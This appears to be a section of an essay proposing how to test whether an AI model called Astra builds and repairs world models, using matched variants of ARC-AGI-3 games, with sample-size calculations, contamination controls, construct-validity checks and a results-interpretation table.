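These tests should run in the Standard harness, in the Provider Adapter and in a sandbox where Astra can run code, mainly to compare how much a changed rule hurts Astra's performance in each. If Astra copes with a new rule only when it keeps its hidden reasoning, its visible notes were not enough for it to repair its world model.

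Testers should separately check the abilities that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues recommend this so that a model doesn't lose points on reasoning because it struggled with the answer format. Here, the testers could show Astra single pictures and ask where the objects are. If it misreads the recoloured pictures, it may fail the test even if its world model is fine.

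People should play the same versions as Astra. A fresh copy of Astra can play each of the eight versions in a family without remembering the others, but a person would remember the first. Each person should therefore play only one version of any game, with ten people for each version, as in ARC Prize's own testing.

### How many games?

Suppose Astra completes 95% of the original games and the testers want to detect a fall to 85%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the original and changed games are unrelated, the number needed in each group is

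*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 137

A slightly more cautious formula gives 141. The testers would therefore need about 140 games per condition, or 280 in all, but ARC-AGI-3 has only 135.

Matched versions reduce the number, because differences in difficulty between games no longer matter. Only games whose outcome changes carry information. Let *b* be the share of games that Astra wins in the original version and loses in the changed one, and *c* the share where the reverse happens. The fall is *b* − *c*, and the number of games needed is

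*n* = [1.96√(*b* + *c*) + 0.84√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² / (*b* − *c*)²

| Won, then lost (*b*) | Lost, then won (*c*) | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14.25% | 4.25% | 143 |
| 12% | 2% | 108 |
| 10% | 0% | 77 |

The top row assumes that winning one version of a game is independent of winning the other. Even so, the testers have to design only 143 games instead of 280, though Astra plays each one twice. In the bottom row, the change only turns wins into losses. Six such losses would be enough to detect the fall, since the chance of six changes all going the same way by luck is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The middle row is a reasonable guess for planning, so the testers should aim for about 110 families of games. With only the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, they would have less than an even chance of detecting the fall, even under the assumptions of the bottom row.

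Counting levels instead of games would not solve the problem. The 25 public games have 183 levels, but an agent that misunderstands a game tends to fail one level after another. If results within a game have a correlation of 0.5, the 183 levels provide only about as much information as 44 independent levels.

Seven comparisons at the 5% level would also give about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among them would solve this but raise the number in the middle row from 108 to 172. Naming one main comparison in advance, preferably the changed rule, and treating the other six as exploratory would avoid that increase.

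Astra should also play the original version of each game twice, to show how often its results differ when the game hasn't changed. Such differences can be large. In a run that Rodionov later excluded, an agent took 1,008 actions on the first level of a game where the human baseline is 61. Most benchmark designers ignore this variation. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

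With eight versions and one repeat for each of 110 families, Astra would play 990 games. At about $340 a game, its price in the Provider Adapter, this would cost roughly $340,000 for one harness. Testing ten people on each version would take 8,800 attempts and cost about $112,000 before bonuses. A smaller study with only the original, the repeat and the changed rule would cost about a third as much for Astra and a quarter as much for people.

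### Familiar games and lucky runs

A model may have seen a game, or many like it, in training. ARC Prize found a sign of this with an earlier benchmark. Its prompt gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours, yet the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes how a company could prepare a model without seeing the private tasks. The company could have a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not.

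The games therefore have to be secret and also work differently from the public ones, and the testers should write them after the model's training has ended. As a control, Astra could play some older public games that people find as hard as the new ones. If it did much better on the older games, familiarity would be the likely reason. Hiding a game's name helps, but Rodionov points out that a model might still recognise a public game from its pictures. The harness should also block any outside source that could reveal which game the agent is playing.

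The people who build a harness can overfit too. ARC Prize hired researchers to develop general harnesses on three public games. On the rest of the public set, the harnesses worked very well on some games and not at all on others. Rodionov says he developed his first agent mostly on one public game, ls20. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. In the proposed test, developers could practise on a few families that don't count towards the result.

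Choosing the best of several runs also inflates a score. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of winning each of 25 games. Its score will vary by about 8 points from run to run, and the best of six runs will average about 90%. Astra's 99.9% was the best of six effort settings in the Provider Adapter, where the average was 98.3%, so the choice made little difference. It could matter much more for a weaker agent. The testers should name the harness and the effort setting in advance and report every run.

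Technical failures can have the same effect. Rodionov explains that struggling agents take longer, so their runs are more likely to hit a service fault or a usage limit. Restarting only the interrupted games therefore tends to discard bad results. In his second study, he restarted all 25 games after any unrecoverable failure, which happened once, when a computer rebooted. With matched games, testers could replay every version in the affected family.

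### From a score to an ability

Even a clean result would be evidence only about games. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports a claim about the ability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. ARC-AGI-3 similarly leaves out chance and shifting goals, so success there is weak evidence that a model can handle either.

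One check is to compare tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and that the correlations should also separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, which treats each score as

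score = weight × ability + error

where the ability is never observed directly. If the proposed test measures world modelling, a model that predicts new games well should also do well on AutumnBench, and this link should be stronger than the link with tests of general knowledge. The difficulty is that newer models are better at almost everything, so nearly all scores rise together. The comparison should use models of similar general ability.

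Testers can also check why an agent fails or succeeds. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues did this in the study of coloured grids described earlier, by asking for the rule in words as well as the answer. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether failures come from the ability being tested or from something else. For Astra, the testers should sort the lost games by cause, such as a misread picture, a missing rule, a bad plan or a forgotten fact.

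### Beyond closed games

Open-ended work, unlike a closed game, has no program that can tell whether the agent has succeeded, and it may also require learning over many attempts. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this kind of learning with EBR-bench, a benchmark that uses a complex board game. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience on the benchmark. That result predates Astra, so EBR-bench would be a useful next test for Astra.

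ARC Prize says it is exploring how its next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Such a benchmark will be valuable but harder to interpret. If a judge decides what counts as a good new idea, the score will partly reflect the judge's taste, and two versions of a task are hard to match when nobody knows the best answer to either. It would help to open up the goals gradually, starting with tasks that have several acceptable endings, then tasks with no upper limit on points, and finally goals that the agent chooses and people judge without knowing who chose them.

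A bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, goes much further towards real work. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The tasks are:

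1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for new novels.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
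7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

A panel that both men accept will judge whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's later prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On 2 September 2026, the day before Astra's release, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). Neither Brundage nor the judges appear to have published a count. Marcus's count is probably out of date, particularly for video games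 and formal proofs, where AI has advanced a good deal since.

The bet is a reasonable test of general ability but a poor one of world models. Four of the tasks are meant to require the abilities of the most gifted humans, and an AI must do at least two of those to complete the required eight. A system could have excellent world models and still be poor at writing screenplays. The standard of proof also varies between tasks. For task 10, the system must succeed on 20 papers out of 20, and a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time.

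The tasks about films, novels and video games are more useful here because they require keeping track of a changing situation. Testers could adapt them to the matched design by writing a new story, changing one fact in a second version (such as who saw the letter), and asking the same questions about both. The right answers should change for questions that depend on that fact and stay the same for the rest. This would extend the test beyond closed games without requiring anyone to judge literary merit.

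### Reading the results

The conclusions below assume that the testers have ruled out faulty games and that people cope with the change.

| Pattern of results | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Predictions and success survive every change, and edits to the notes change the moves as predicted | Astra builds, uses and repairs general world models, at least for games of this kind |
| Success survives recolouring but not a changed rule | Astra's model doesn't depend on appearance, but Astra is slow to give up an old rule |
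| Success falls after recolouring | Astra treats colour as part of the rules, or the old colours recalled something from its training |
| Success survives all changes except randomness | Astra treats one failed action as proof that a rule is wrong |
| Predictions stay accurate but success falls | Planning or carrying out the plan is at fault |
| Success survives but the written model predicts badly | Astra relies on a model that it hasn't written down, or the game doesn't require a complete one |
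| Edits to the notes have no effect on the moves | The notes are a by-product, or Astra has the same facts from another source |
| A changed rule does harm only in the Standard harness | Repairing the model depends on hidden reasoning or better memory |
| Astra does well on public games but worse on new ones of equal difficulty | Familiarity accounts for part of the published scores |
| Success survives in closed games but not with open-ended goals | Astra can model how a world works but is weaker at deciding what to do in it |
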